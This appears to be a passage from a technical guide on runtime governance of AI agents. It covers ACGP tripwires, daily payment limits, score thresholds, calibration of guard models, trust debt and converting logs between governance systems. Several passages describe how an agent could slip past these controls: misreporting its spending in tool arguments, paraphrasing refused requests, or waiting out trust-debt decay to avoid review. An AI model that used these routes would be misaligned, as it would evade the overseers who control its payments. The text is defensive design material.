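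In ACGP, a tripwire is a condition whose author chooses the response: nudge, escalate, block or halt. Only a tripwire may halt the agent, since a bad quality score can at most block an action. A contract that makes the daily limit "a tripwire" could therefore end the run in one system and produce only advice in another.

Older writing on AI safety uses the word for a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it detects signs of dangerous behaviour.

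### Which rules suit a tripwire

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a test for deciding which rules to enforce while an agent is running. Software must be able to detect the event before it happens. The rule must be determinate, meaning clear enough to apply without judgement, and time-sensitive, meaning that a later review would come too late. Koch adds that the intervention must be tolerable in practice.

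| House rule | Observable in advance? | Determinate? | Time-sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $50,000 a day | Yes, if the host supplies the total | Yes | Yes, because a transfer is hard to recover |
| Never pay an account on the blocked list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not pay suspicious invoices | Partly | No | Yes |
| Treat small suppliers fairly | No, because a pattern appears only over many payments | No | Usually not |

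Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent. A list of approved vendors and an approval limit of €5,000 score high, while a requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low and is left to audits and human review. Koch argues for this method but doesn't test it, and describes the criteria as heuristics.

A company can replace a vague rule with a measurable one. "Do not pay suspicious invoices" might become "do not pay an account number that changed within the past week". Koch warns that this can narrow a broad requirement into a misleading one. The new rule would miss a false invoice from a fraudster whose account has been in the register for a year.

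A rule that passes the test is suitable for runtime enforcement. But a tripwire fires regardless of how well the agent has reasoned, so the company should use one only where good reasoning would not justify breaking the rule.

### The parts to specify

The market-wide circuit breakers on US stock exchanges are a tripwire with carefully defined parts. They halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The table compares the rules in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) with the questions the house rule leaves open.

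| Part | Circuit breakers | Daily payment limit |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The fall from the previous day's closing price reaches 7%, 13% or 20% | Does the total include the proposed payment? |
| Meaning of "true" | The market has fallen too far | Is the payment over the limit or within it? |
| Scope | Trading across US stock markets | Does the limit cover one agent or all of them? |
| State and time window | One trading day; the 7% and 13% levels apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | When does the day begin? |
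| Response | A halt of at least 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Does the layer refuse the payment or stop the agent? |
| Reset | Trading reopens by a set procedure; the 7% and 13% levels can each fire once a day | May the agent make a smaller payment afterwards? |
| Override | The FAQ provides for none | Who may let the payment through? |

Because the reference price is fixed, there is no dispute about where a fall began. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government summary, explains that the markets convert the percentages into index levels each day. If the index closes at 5,000, the first level for the next day is 4,650. If the index hits 4,650, recovers to 4,800 after the halt and drops to 4,650 again, trading continues because that level has already triggered a halt. The next halt comes at 4,350.

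These rules left little to decide on 9 March 2020, when the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening. Trading stopped for about 15 minutes, as Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020) reported. It was the first market-wide halt since October 1997.

A payment limit is harder to write than a market circuit breaker. The circuit breaker responds to a fall in prices that has already happened, whereas the limit has to stop a payment that would exceed it before the payment goes through.

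### Writing the condition

A condition in ACGP compares a field with a fixed value or calls a named function. Authors can combine conditions with `all`, `any` and `NOT`. This tripwire blocks any single payment above $50,000:

```yaml
- id: single_payment_cap
  when: { hook: "tool_call", tool: "pay_invoice" }
  condition: args.amount > 50000
  on_fail: { decision: block, reason: "Payment exceeds $50,000" }
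```

The `when` line limits the tripwire to calls to the payment tool. Without it, the tripwire applies at every interception point.

A tripwire's condition is true when the action breaks the rule. ACGP's ordinary rule checks are true when the action is allowed, as in `args.trade_value <= 50000`. Using that condition in a tripwire would block every trade up to $50,000 and let larger ones through.

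It is easy to write a tripwire's condition backwards. Sample output for a checking tool in ACGP's specification suggests the condition `exceeds_rate(agent_id, 50, "1d") == false`, which would fire while the agent was still within its limit. One of OpenAI's examples is meant to stop requests for help with maths homework, but its tripwire fires when `isMathHomework` is false, so it would let the homework through and stop everything else. The same example in OpenAI's developer guide has the correct value, true. Testing one payment below the limit and one above it would reveal the error.

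Before a policy takes effect, ACGP requires the software to check every condition's grammar, function names, arguments and fields. A single invalid tripwire makes the whole policy fail to load. The check catches a misspelt function name, but it misses a reversed condition because the condition is still grammatically valid.

ACGP's sample budget tripwire has two other faults. Its condition is `args.total_spend > args.budget_limit`, but the grammar allows only a fixed value on the right, so a strict check should reject it. More seriously, `args` holds the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. A model that reported its total spending as zero would not trigger the tripwire. The total and the limit should come from records that the model cannot edit.

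### Counting payments and defining a day

ACGP provides the function `recent_tool_sum` for running totals. The call `recent_tool_sum("pay_invoice", "args.amount", "1d")` adds up the amounts in recent calls to the payment tool. The specification does not define whether "recent" includes the payment under evaluation, and the outcome for the invoice depends on that definition.

| Amount compared with $50,000 | Total | Does the tripwire fire? |
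|---|---|---|
| Payments already made | $41,000 | No |
| Payments already made, plus the invoice | $53,400 | Yes |

If `recent_tool_sum` leaves out the proposed payment, the invoice goes through and the tripwire fires only on the next one. Whoever writes the tripwire can't add the $12,400 inside the condition, because the grammar has no arithmetic. The grammar also doesn't list `recent_tool_sum` among its functions, although a later table requires all software to support it. One product might therefore reject a policy that another accepts.

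The host can avoid these problems by calculating the total, including the proposed payment, and putting it in `meta`, the field for data supplied by the implementation. The condition `meta.total_after_payment > 50000` fits the grammar and does what the house rule requires.

The choice between `>` and `>=` matters too. The house rule permits a $9,000 payment that would bring the day's total to exactly $50,000, but `>=` would block it. Cboe, which runs several US stock exchanges, publishes a specification for limits on how much a firm may trade (Cboe, 2026). It describes one limit as firing when the total "exceeds" the set value, but the formula beside that description uses `>=`.

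Some of Cboe's limits count only completed trades, while others include open orders. The accounts-payable agent's payment limit must likewise either count only completed payments or also include those waiting for approval. Including them is safer, but a waiting payment then takes up part of the day's limit even if a manager later refuses it.

The word "day" is just as ambiguous. Suppose the agent paid the $41,000 at 3 p.m. on Monday and proposes the invoice at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

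| Time window | Total with the invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar day | $12,400 | The payment passes |
| Rolling 24 hours | $53,400 | The tripwire fires until 3 p.m. |

If a $50,000 daily limit covers a calendar day, the agent can pay $50,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $50,000 ten minutes later. A rolling window prevents this, though staff may find it harder to predict when a large payment will pass. A calendar-day limit also needs a time zone. According to *Issuing spending controls*, the payment company Stripe's guide to limits on the cards it issues, daily limits restart at midnight UTC, which is 8 p.m. in New York in summer. ACGP doesn't specify whether "1d" means a calendar day or a rolling window.

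The sum function specifies a tool but no agent, so it is also unclear whether the total covers one agent's payments or all agents' payments. Stripe applies a cardholder's limit across all of that person's cards, and counts spending on a replaced card toward the new card's limit. Agent limits need to work similarly, or a replacement agent could spend another $50,000 the same day. ACGP partly addresses this by tying per-agent limits to a stable identifier instead of a session, so restarting a session does not reset them.

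### Two payments at the same moment

Simultaneous evaluations can let payments exceed the daily limit, just as they can let split invoices get past the rule against them. If the day's total is $41,000 and the agent proposes paying two suppliers $6,200 each, each evaluation adds only its own payment and gets $47,200. Both payments pass, and the total becomes $53,400.

*Token Budgets* (2026), a study of agents that overspend, compares several ways of sharing a budget. In its experiment, three simultaneous model calls share a budget of 60 units, and each call is estimated to use 31. In an unprotected version, each call checks the budget first and records its use only afterwards, so all three can pass the check before any use is recorded. Another version locks the budget while each call reserves its 31 units. A second reservation fails because it would bring the total to 62.

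The experiment also includes a version that divides the budget in advance. This prevents two calls from spending the same units, but each of the three calls gets only 20 of the 60 units, which is too few for any of them. The accounts department would have the same problem if it divided its remaining $9,000 between two agents. Neither could make a $6,200 payment from its $4,500 share, although the company could afford one.

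When an agent can share its budget with other agents, the transfers need their own checks. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that delegates work also hands over part of its budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. A payment limit should reject negative amounts for the same reason.

A system that reserves money also needs a rule for uncertain outcomes. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) releases a reservation if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. A company could do the same when a bank connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, and keep counting the $6,200 until it learns whether the money left.

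An ACGP tripwire cannot reserve money, because evaluating a condition must not change any stored data. The host has to reserve the money itself or finish each payment before evaluating the next, but ACGP's tripwire rules don't require it to do either.

Some services accept a small overshoot instead. Cboe adds up trades after they happen and then tells its systems to reject new orders, normally within a millisecond, but it warns that a firm may still exceed its limit. Stripe's totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, during which an agent that paid $500 every second could spend another $15,000. To stay within $50,000, a company that relied on Stripe's total would need to set the limit at about $35,000 or keep its own count.

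### False alarms

ACGP's sample tripwire for dangerous database operations shows how a text match can go wrong. It halts the session if a query contains "DROP", "DELETE FROM" or "TRUNCATE", unless the table is on a list of tables from which deletion is allowed. Suppose the accounts-payable agent looks up a supplier's invoices with this query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'DROPBOX'
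```

The query only reads data, but it contains "DROP", so the tripwire halts the session. The same tripwire would miss `UPDATE invoices SET amount = 0`, which overwrites the amount on every invoice. ACGP doesn't define whether text matches are case-sensitive. If they are, `drop table invoices` gets past the tripwire, and databases accept the command in lower case.

The sample also reads the query from a field called `action.query`, but ACGP's minimum record of an action has only a name and parameters. If the host stores the query among the parameters, that field is missing. ACGP treats a tripwire it cannot evaluate as a violation, so any query to a table outside the list could halt the session.

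When the tripwire fires, the session ends and the remaining invoices are left unpaid. But the message is "Dangerous database operation blocked", so an employee would expect the agent to have skipped one query and carried on. The message should describe the response: "Session stopped after a possible deletion. An administrator must restart the agent."

A better design would give the agent a database login that cannot delete or overwrite records, and set the tripwire to "block". A false alarm would then stop one lookup instead of a day's payments. The company could also test the condition on last month's queries before enforcing it, to see how often it would have fired on harmless ones.

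### When several tripwires fire

ACGP's strictest-wins rule also applies when several tripwires fire on the same action.

Authors can also label a tripwire "standard", "critical" or "severe", but the label doesn't affect the response. A "severe" tripwire set to "nudge" is weaker than a "standard" one set to "block". An auditor should therefore check the configured response rather than the label.

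A halt ends the evaluation immediately, which can leave the same gaps in the record that a "deny" in Strands leaves when it skips the remaining checks.

### Reset and override

Once the daily limit has blocked the invoice, the agent might propose a $3,000 payment to another supplier. If the layer evaluates each payment afresh, this one passes and brings the total to $44,000. By contrast, after a breach of Cboe's limits, the exchange rejects all new orders until an authorised user raises the limit above the firm's current total. Such a lock makes sense when a breach suggests that the agent is faulty or under attack, but a fresh evaluation is enough after an ordinary large invoice.

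Cboe also lets a trading firm hand control of its limits to the clearing firm that settles its trades. The trading firm can then view the limits but not change them. A company could likewise give control of the daily limit to its finance director instead of the team that runs the agent. Cboe's method of updating limits carries a risk, however. When a firm uploads a file of changes, the exchange deletes any existing rule that the file omits. If a payment system worked this way, someone who raised the daily limit in a hurry could accidentally delete the blocked list.

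Policy inheritance is a less obvious way to override a tripwire. In ACGP, a department's policy can inherit from the company's and replace a company tripwire by defining one with the same name. ACGP's example lowers a limit from $50,000 to $25,000, but the merging rules do not require the replacement to be stricter. A department could raise the limit to $500,000 or change "block" to "nudge". An auditor should examine the merged policy, because that is the one the software evaluates.

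Ordinary program code can also override a tripwire. In OpenAI's separate guardrails library, a tripwire normally stops the request, but the calling program can set `suppress_tripwire` to true and handle the violation itself. Anyone who can edit that program can therefore override the tripwire. The library also treats a check that fails to run as if it had not triggered the tripwire, unless the developer changes the default.

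Restarting an agent after a halt is a decision for a person. ACGP recommends that two people approve the restart at GT-5, its highest level of oversight. Below that level, implementers choose whether an administrator must clear the halt. The specification for the daily limit should name that administrator and require the record to include a reason for the restart.

### Kill switches

A kill switch lets a person stop an agent without waiting for a tripwire to fire. An accounts manager might need one if a supplier phones to report that the agent is paying a fraudster, because every payment could be within the tripwires' limits.

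At GT-5, ACGP requires a kill switch that only authorised operators can use. It must interrupt any evaluation in progress and prevent further governed actions until someone clears it. The record must include who used it, when and why, what they did, and the agent's state at that moment. ACGP does not standardise the command, so staff have to learn and practise the procedure for each product. ACGP also calls its automatic "halt" response a "kill-switch", which adds some confusion.

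The required switch stops only actions that pass through the governance layer. It cannot recall a payment that has reached the bank, and it may not stop an agent that has another route to the payment service. The emergency procedure should therefore include cancelling the agent's bank credentials and asking the bank to stop any payments still in progress.

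## Setting thresholds

The $10,000 approval limit applies to the payment amount, which the governance layer can read from the request. Many governance layers also set thresholds on scores, such as an estimate of how risky a payment is. The company then has to establish what the score means and at what score the response should change.

### From a score to a response

ACGP compares an action's risk, which is one minus its weighted quality score, with three limits. The limits fall as the level of oversight rises from GT-0 to GT-5. ACGP blocks any action whose risk is above the "escalate" limit.

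| Level | "ok" up to | "nudge" up to | "escalate" up to | Response to a risk of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | ok |
| GT-1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | ok |
| GT-2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | nudge |
| GT-3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | nudge |
| GT-4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | nudge |
| GT-5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | escalate |

A company can set its own limits in a policy, but ACGP applies the lower of the policy's limit and the level's. At GT-5, for example, an action with a risk of 0.30 still goes to a person even if the policy accepts risks up to 0.40.

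The agent's level can matter as much as the score, and assigning the level also involves thresholds. Wang and colleagues rate twelve capabilities of an agent from 0 to 3 to place it in one of four tiers. The cut-offs work out at 9, 18 and 27 of the 36 possible points. An agent gets 1 point for decision authority if it handles routine tasks alone but needs approval for external actions, and 2 if it works within set limits and escalates only exceptional cases. The accounts-payable agent fits both descriptions. If its other ratings add up to 17, the choice between 1 and 2 points decides its tier.

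A weighted sum also lets good scores make up for a very low one. Tool safety, which covers permissions and input checks, has a weight of 0.20. A payment that scores 0.0 on tool safety and 1.0 on the other four dimensions has a risk of 0.20, so it gets "ok" at every level up to GT-3 and only a "nudge" above that. A company that cannot accept this needs a separate rule for unsafe tool use.

The direction of the scale can also cause errors. ACGP's *Evaluation Walkthrough* scores each check from 0 for no risk to 1 for maximum risk, the reverse of the specification's quality scores. Its example, a $150,000 share purchase, scores 0.215 in total, which results in "nudge" at GT-3. Software that followed the specification would treat that total as a quality score, calculate a risk of 0.785 and return "block". The walkthrough also gives the "nudge" limit as 0.35 in one place and 0.30 in another.

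### Values exactly on the limit

When a value falls exactly on a limit, ACGP applies the milder response, so a quality of 0.7 should produce "ok" at GT-1. But most programs store decimals as binary fractions, which cannot represent 0.7 or 0.3 exactly. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 1.0 − 0.7 comes to 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than the stored value of 0.3.

| Order of operations | Value compared with 0.30 | GT-1 | GT-4 |
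|---|---|---|---|
| Compare, then round | 0.30000000000000004 | nudge | escalate |
| Round to four places, then compare | 0.3000 | ok | nudge |

At GT-4, the order of rounding and comparison determines whether a manager has to review the payment. ACGP requires software to record scores to exactly four decimal places but does not specify whether to round before comparing them. Its sample code subtracts and compares without rounding. In ordinary Python, that code returns "nudge" for a quality of 0.7 at GT-1, contrary to ACGP's boundary rule. The log would then show a risk of 0.3000, a limit of 0.30 and a response that appears wrong.

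A specification can avoid this by requiring software to round scores before comparing them, or to store scores and thresholds as whole numbers of ten-thousandths, so that 0.3000 becomes 3,000. Payment systems often store money in cents for the same reason. Rounding treats a risk of 0.30004 as 0.3000, but no scorer is precise enough for that difference to matter.

### What a score of 0.30 means

A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted problem occurs. For example, about 30% of payments with a calibrated fraud score of 0.30 are fraudulent. ACGP does not define its risk as a probability, and it leaves the scorers' prompts and calibration data to each product, so it standardises the limits but not the scale they apply to. If two products score the same agent reasoning at 0.90 and 0.70, and that score has a weight of 0.25, their risks differ by 0.05, which is enough to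 turn an "ok" into a "nudge".

A common measure of calibration puts cases with similar scores into groups and compares each group's average score with what actually happened:

`calibration error = sum of (share of cases in group × |average score − actual rate|)`

Suppose 900 invoices have a fraud score of 0.05 and 1% of them are fraudulent, while 100 have a score of 0.60 and 20% are fraudulent. The average gap between score and actual fraud rate, weighted by group size, is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.076. The scores in the second group are three times the actual fraud rate, and a threshold is likely to stop those invoices, even though the average error looks small.

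A scorer can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content. Two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates than the paper's own model, which had the lowest average calibration error (0.0875). The paper also counts wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence, because a threshold on confidence cannot catch them.

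*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) gives an extreme example of a cut-off that failed when it was reused. The paper tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe's scores perfectly separated safe from unsafe cases, but its inherited cut-off put them all in the same class. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, was 0.500, no better than always giving the same answer. Changing only the cut-off raised this to 0.972. The new cut-off came from only 12 scenarios, so recalibration can require little data when a probe's scores already separate the cases well.

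Thresholds are of little use with some scorers. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that wrote out its reasoning before answering gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless cases, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. A company that buys a reasoning guard like this one should treat its answer as yes or no, since moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6 would change almost nothing. A simpler guard that returned only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a single adjustment reduced to 1.5%.

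*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing content changed guard models' safety scores, and that smaller models were less consistent. An agent that rewrites a refused request may therefore be scored as safer without changing what it proposes to do.

### Language models as judges of agents

Many layers use a language model to score an agent's actions, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with those of doctoral students with expertise in safety. On 25 test cases for each of two agents, their agreement was 0.72 and 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement on a small sample, but it concerns whether an action was safe, so it does not establish that a score of 0.30 from the model is equivalent to a 0.30 from a person.

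*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the judges' scores followed human scores closely enough in retail tasks for a simple linear correction to work, but their safety scores were among those that differed most from human judgement. The paper recommends calibrating each measure separately in each domain and keeping human review for safety. In the accounts department, a correction worked out on supplier emails might not apply to payments.

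A company can set a cut-off from its own records even if it has no examples of attacks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) did this for a classifier that checks agents' replies. The paper ranked 192 legitimate replies by score and placed the cut-off just above the fourth-highest, so that at most three of them, or 1.6%, would raise an alarm. If later replies resemble these, the expected false-alarm rate is about 2.1%, with roughly a one-in-twenty chance, given the sample size, that the true rate is above 4%. The method controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier will miss.

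### The open problem in path-based risk

Kaptein and colleagues intend their framework's policy scores to be probabilities, but they call calibration "the central open problem." Kyvvu's own platform treats its scores as indicators of severity instead, because too few records of real violations exist to calibrate them.

The difference matters because the framework combines scores as if they were probabilities:

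`combined risk = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × … × (1 − π_n)`

If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined risk is 0.40. That is correct if the scores are independent, well-calibrated probabilities. But if 0.05 only means "minor concern", ten minor concerns can stop a payment that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also counts the same fact twice when policies overlap. If two policies each return 0.7 because the agent has read customer records, the combined risk is 0.91, although there is only one reason for concern. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that adding policies can block useful work and that companies lack tools for detecting this.

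They would ideally derive the thresholds from a risk budget, the expected number of violating tasks that a company will tolerate at any moment. This also needs calibrated scores. Their budget adds up only the risk at the last step of each task, so an external email that scores 0.7 would add nothing if the agent then finished with a harmless step that scored 0. A company that uses such a budget should count the riskiest step, or every step, instead.

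### Fixed rules and scores

Kaptein and colleagues expect most company policies to be yes-or-no rules that check, for example, whether an approval was given or a sensitivity limit was exceeded. A fixed rule takes little compute, an auditor can recompute its result, and the layer can show the agent exactly what to correct. A fixed rule that uses a measured quantity, such as an amount of money, also needs no calibration.

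A fixed rule considers only the factors its author included. A rule that requires approval for invoices over $10,000 holds a $10,001 invoice from a supplier the company has paid every month for years. It lets through a $9,800 invoice that arrived on a Saturday, from a supplier whose bank details changed the day before, in wording unlike the supplier's earlier invoices. None of the second invoice's warning signs would justify a separate rule, because each is usually innocent. A system can combine them into a score and use it to send the invoice to a person for review.

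Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, recommend using fixed rules for actions that the company has explicitly restricted and a language model to assess actions whose acceptability depends on the situation. They give an illustrative example but don't test the combination. The division is still sensible for the accounts department, provided that a good score from the model can never override a fixed rule. Otherwise, a well-written false invoice could score well enough to lift the daily limit.

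A language model may also score the same action differently on two occasions. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating its evaluation as another step in the agent's path. The layer then compares the recorded score with a fixed cut-off, and an auditor can repeat that comparison without rerunning the model.

### Choosing a cut-off by cost

A detector's error rates reveal little about the workload it creates until the company knows how common harmful actions are. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones produces:

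- 50 × 0.90 = 45 real cases
- 9,950 × 0.02 = 199 false alarms
- 45 + 199 = 244 cases in total, of which 18% are real

Reviewing these cases takes about 12 hours at three minutes each. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A vendor's test result can therefore be accurate but misleading about daily use.

The company can move the cut-off to catch more harmful actions or to raise fewer false alarms. The table uses invented error rates for two further cut-offs and a reviewer cost of $60 an hour, or $3 per case.

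| Cut-off | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Review time | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 50 | 20 | 2.5 hours | $150 |
| Medium | 45 of 50 | 199 | 12.2 hours | $732 |
| Low | 49 of 50 | 995 | 52.2 hours | $3,132 |

`daily cost = review cost + harmful actions missed × average cost of one`

If a missed harmful action costs $200 on average, the high cut-off costs $4,150 a day, the medium one $1,732 and the low one $3,332. The medium cut-off is the cheapest for any average between about $39 and $600. Above $600, the low cut-off is the cheapest, even with its 52 hours of review. If reviewers approve a quarter of the harmful actions they receive, sending them more of these actions saves less, and the $600 limit rises to $800. A fuller calculation would add the cost of delaying legitimate payments.

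The average can also hide the most expensive harmful actions. One wrong payment of $12,400 costs as much as 62 harmful actions at $200 each, so the company should probably set separate cut-offs for payments and for supplier lookups.

Wang and colleagues also chose their system's operating point by cost, which they describe as operator time plus wrongly blocked actions. Taken literally, this definition leaves out undetected violations, so a system that never intervened would have the lowest cost. Their stated aim includes keeping undetected violations low, so the calculation should count them too.

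Their results show why a buyer should check how a vendor defines its rates. They report a false-positive rate of 0.0121% on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, but they divide false alarms by all detections instead of by all harmless actions, which is the usual definition. For the detector that flagged 244 cases, 199 of them false alarms, the usual rate is 2%, but their definition would give 82%.

A detector can also look accurate because it decides only the easy cases. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guard models that decided cases automatically when their confidence was high enough and passed the rest to a person or a stronger model. A version without the paper's calibration method was accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer than the calibrated version. A buyer should ask what share of cases a detector decides, as well as how accurate those decisions are.

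### Thresholds on an agent's history

One nudge may mean little, while ten in an afternoon suggest that something is wrong with the agent. ACGP's trust debt adds up past responses so that the layer can react to the pattern. By default, an "ok" adds nothing, a flag 0.1, a nudge 0.5, an escalation 1.0, a block 2.0 and a halt 5.0. The debt falls by 5% an hour:

`new debt = old debt × 0.95^(hours since the last evaluation) + debt added now`

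Without new additions, the debt halves in about 13.5 hours. ACGP gives this example:

| Time | Response | Debt after decay | Added | New debt | Limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Block | 0.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 | – |
| 10:30 | Block | 1.95 | 2.0 | 3.95 | 3: elevated monitoring |
| 11:00 | Nudge and flag | 3.85 | 0.6 | 4.45 | – |
| 12:00 | Halt | 4.23 | 5.0 | 9.23 | 6: restricted mode |
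| 12:10 | Block | 9.15 | 2.0 | 11.15 | 10: review of the agent's level |

Elevated monitoring appears in the record but does not change any response. In restricted mode, every "ok" or "nudge" becomes "escalate", so even a harmless lookup needs a person's decision. If the agent in the example added no more debt after 12:10, its debt would fall back to 6 in about 12 hours. Under an earlier edition of ACGP, which removed 5% every 24 hours instead of every hour, the same fall would take about 12 days.

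The default weights work badly for the accounts-payable agent. Suppose it proposes one legitimate invoice above $10,000 every hour, and each goes to a manager, as the house rules require. Each escalation adds 1.0 to the debt, which reaches 6.03 after the seventh and puts the agent in restricted mode even though it followed the rules. Setting the escalation weight to zero would prevent this, but escalations over suspicious payments would then add nothing to the debt either, because every escalation has the same weight, whatever its cause.

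Trust debt can also miss a slow decline. An agent at GT-2 whose every action has a risk of 0.24 stays just under the "ok" limit and never adds debt. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same problem with agents that drift gradually, and suggest comparing an agent's scores over many tasks with its earlier scores.

ACGP stops a department from raising the debt limits above twice their defaults. It sets no such bound on the weights, although halving every weight has the same effect as doubling every limit. An auditor should check the weights and the decay rate along with the limits.

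The decay of trust debt also has to depend on time. In the *Evaluation Walkthrough*, debt falls by 5% at each evaluation, so an agent could halve its debt with about 14 harmless lookups in a row. The walkthrough also includes a debt limit for "halt", although the specification does not allow trust debt to halt an agent.

Companies may also share scores of this kind. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft by an author at the company Nomotic, attaches a trust score to an agent's identity for other systems to use. Anyone receiving such a score would need to know how the sender calculated it before applying a cut-off.

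### Whether restricted mode adds debt

ACGP calculates the added debt from the "final primary decision". In restricted mode, that term could mean the original "ok" or the "escalate" that replaces it. Suppose an agent has a debt of 6.5 and makes ten harmless lookups, one a minute.

| Decision used | Added per lookup | Debt after ten lookups |
|---|---|---|
| The original "ok" | 0 | 6.4 |
| The "escalate" that replaces it | 1.0 | 16.4 |

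With the original decision, the agent can leave restricted mode about an hour and a half after its debt stood at 6.5. With the replacement, four lookups are enough to trigger a review of its level. After all ten, the agent would have to stay idle for almost 20 hours to bring its debt back to 6, so a busy agent might never leave restricted mode.

ACGP's wording favours calculating the added debt from the original decision, because its evaluation steps calculate the debt before raising the response. The other order would also be circular when an action itself crosses the limit, because the layer needs the new debt to determine whether restricted mode applies. But ACGP calls the raised response the "final post-floor outcome", and ACGP's *Trust Debt and Runtime Posture* places the update after the "final primary intervention", so an implementer could reasonably calculate the debt from the raised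 response instead.

The published examples do not show which reading is correct. In one sample record, restricted mode has raised a flagged "ok" to "escalate". By default, this should add 0.1 to the debt under the first reading or 1.1 under the second, but the record has 0.60, the amount for a flagged nudge. ACGP's *Conformance* (2026) includes a test that takes the original decision as its input, but the test covers elevated monitoring, where both readings give the same result. It names another test, `trust-debt-floor-001`, but does not give its contents. Until the text is clearer, a contract should state that restricted mode adds no debt by itself.

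### Leaving restricted mode

An agent close to a limit can cross it repeatedly. With a debt of 6.02, the accounts-payable agent is in restricted mode, and a manager has to approve even a $300 payment. Four minutes later the debt has decayed below 6, and the same payment would go through without review. One more nudge puts the agent back in restricted mode. Staff would find this hard to follow, and an agent could avoid the review by waiting.

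The usual remedy is a separate exit value. The agent might enter restricted mode above 6 and leave it only below 4. Falling from 6 to 4 would take nearly eight hours if no new debt were added. A minimum time in restricted mode also works, like the 15-minute trading halt on stock exchanges.

The ACGP specification has neither. The agent's mode at each evaluation depends on which limits its debt has currently reached. *Trust Debt and Runtime Posture* adds that stricter oversight continues until any required review has been cleared, but a review is required only at a debt of 10. An agent whose debt moves back and forth around 6 never triggers a review, so the company would have to add an exit value itself and record it with the other limits.

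## Testing whether two implementations mean the same thing

A company that replaces its governance layer, or runs two at once, needs to know whether a word in one log describes the same events as a word in the other. It can start with a translation test, which involves converting a log into the other system's vocabulary, converting it back and comparing the result with the original.

### Translating a log

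Suppose ACGP's software, in active mode, records eight decisions about the accounts-payable agent in one session. The table converts each into the AARM decision with the nearest effect, then back.

| What happened | ACGP | AARM | Back in ACGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid a $300 invoice | `ok` | `ALLOW` | `ok` |
| It paid a $900 invoice, marked for review | `ok` plus `flag` | `ALLOW` | `ok` |
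| It received advice and paid unchanged | `nudge` | `ALLOW` | `ok` |
| The software moved a payment to tomorrow | `nudge` with a modification | `MODIFY` | `nudge` with a modification |
| The agent had to submit a payment again | `nudge` | `DENY` | `block` |
| The $12,400 invoice waited for a manager | `escalate` | `STEP_UP` | `escalate` |
| A payment would have broken the daily limit | `block` | `DENY` | `block` |
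| A payment to a sanctioned supplier ended the session | `halt` | `DENY` | `block` |

Four of the eight records come back changed. The flag disappears, so nobody reading the converted log would know to review the $900 invoice. "Nudge" has no exact counterpart and can become any of three AARM decisions, depending on its settings. If the log contains only the word "nudge", the converter has to guess which one.

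The last row matters most because the agent stopped in the original session, but in the converted log the layer refused one payment and the agent could carry on. If the company converted its rules in the same way, the agent would carry on after trying to pay a sanctioned supplier. An AARM product may end the session as an extra feature, but none of the five decisions requires it to.

The losses also affect any score calculated from the log. Under ACGP's default weights and ignoring decay, the original session adds 9.6 to the agent's trust debt, while the converted log adds 7.5. The conversion reduces the amount added by the halt and increases the amount added by the nudge that became a block.

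Converting from AARM to ACGP is also inexact. If an AARM layer defers a payment because the supplier's record has not loaded, the closest ACGP decision is "escalate", which asks a person instead of waiting for the record. Converting "escalate" back to AARM gives `STEP_UP` instead of the original deferral.

A perfect round trip doesn't prove that the translation is right. A converter could turn "nudge" into `STEP_UP` and "escalate" into `DEFER`, then reverse both on the way back. Those records would return unchanged, but the AARM log would show managers reviewing payments for which the agent had only received advice.

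A converted log is safer if it keeps the original word, the specification's edition and the mode beside the translation, and records separately whether the action ran and whether the session continued. Adapters are planned for ACGP to work with two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and ACGP lists its criteria for lossless conversion as unfinished.

Translation can be necessary even within one company's products. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, a guide to testing implementations of the Agent Governance Toolkit, requires exactly AARM's five decisions. But Microsoft also plans to make ACS the policy language of the toolkit's next version. ACS has no equivalent of `DEFER`, and converting its `warn` verdict to `ALLOW` would lose the warning.

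### Counting refusals

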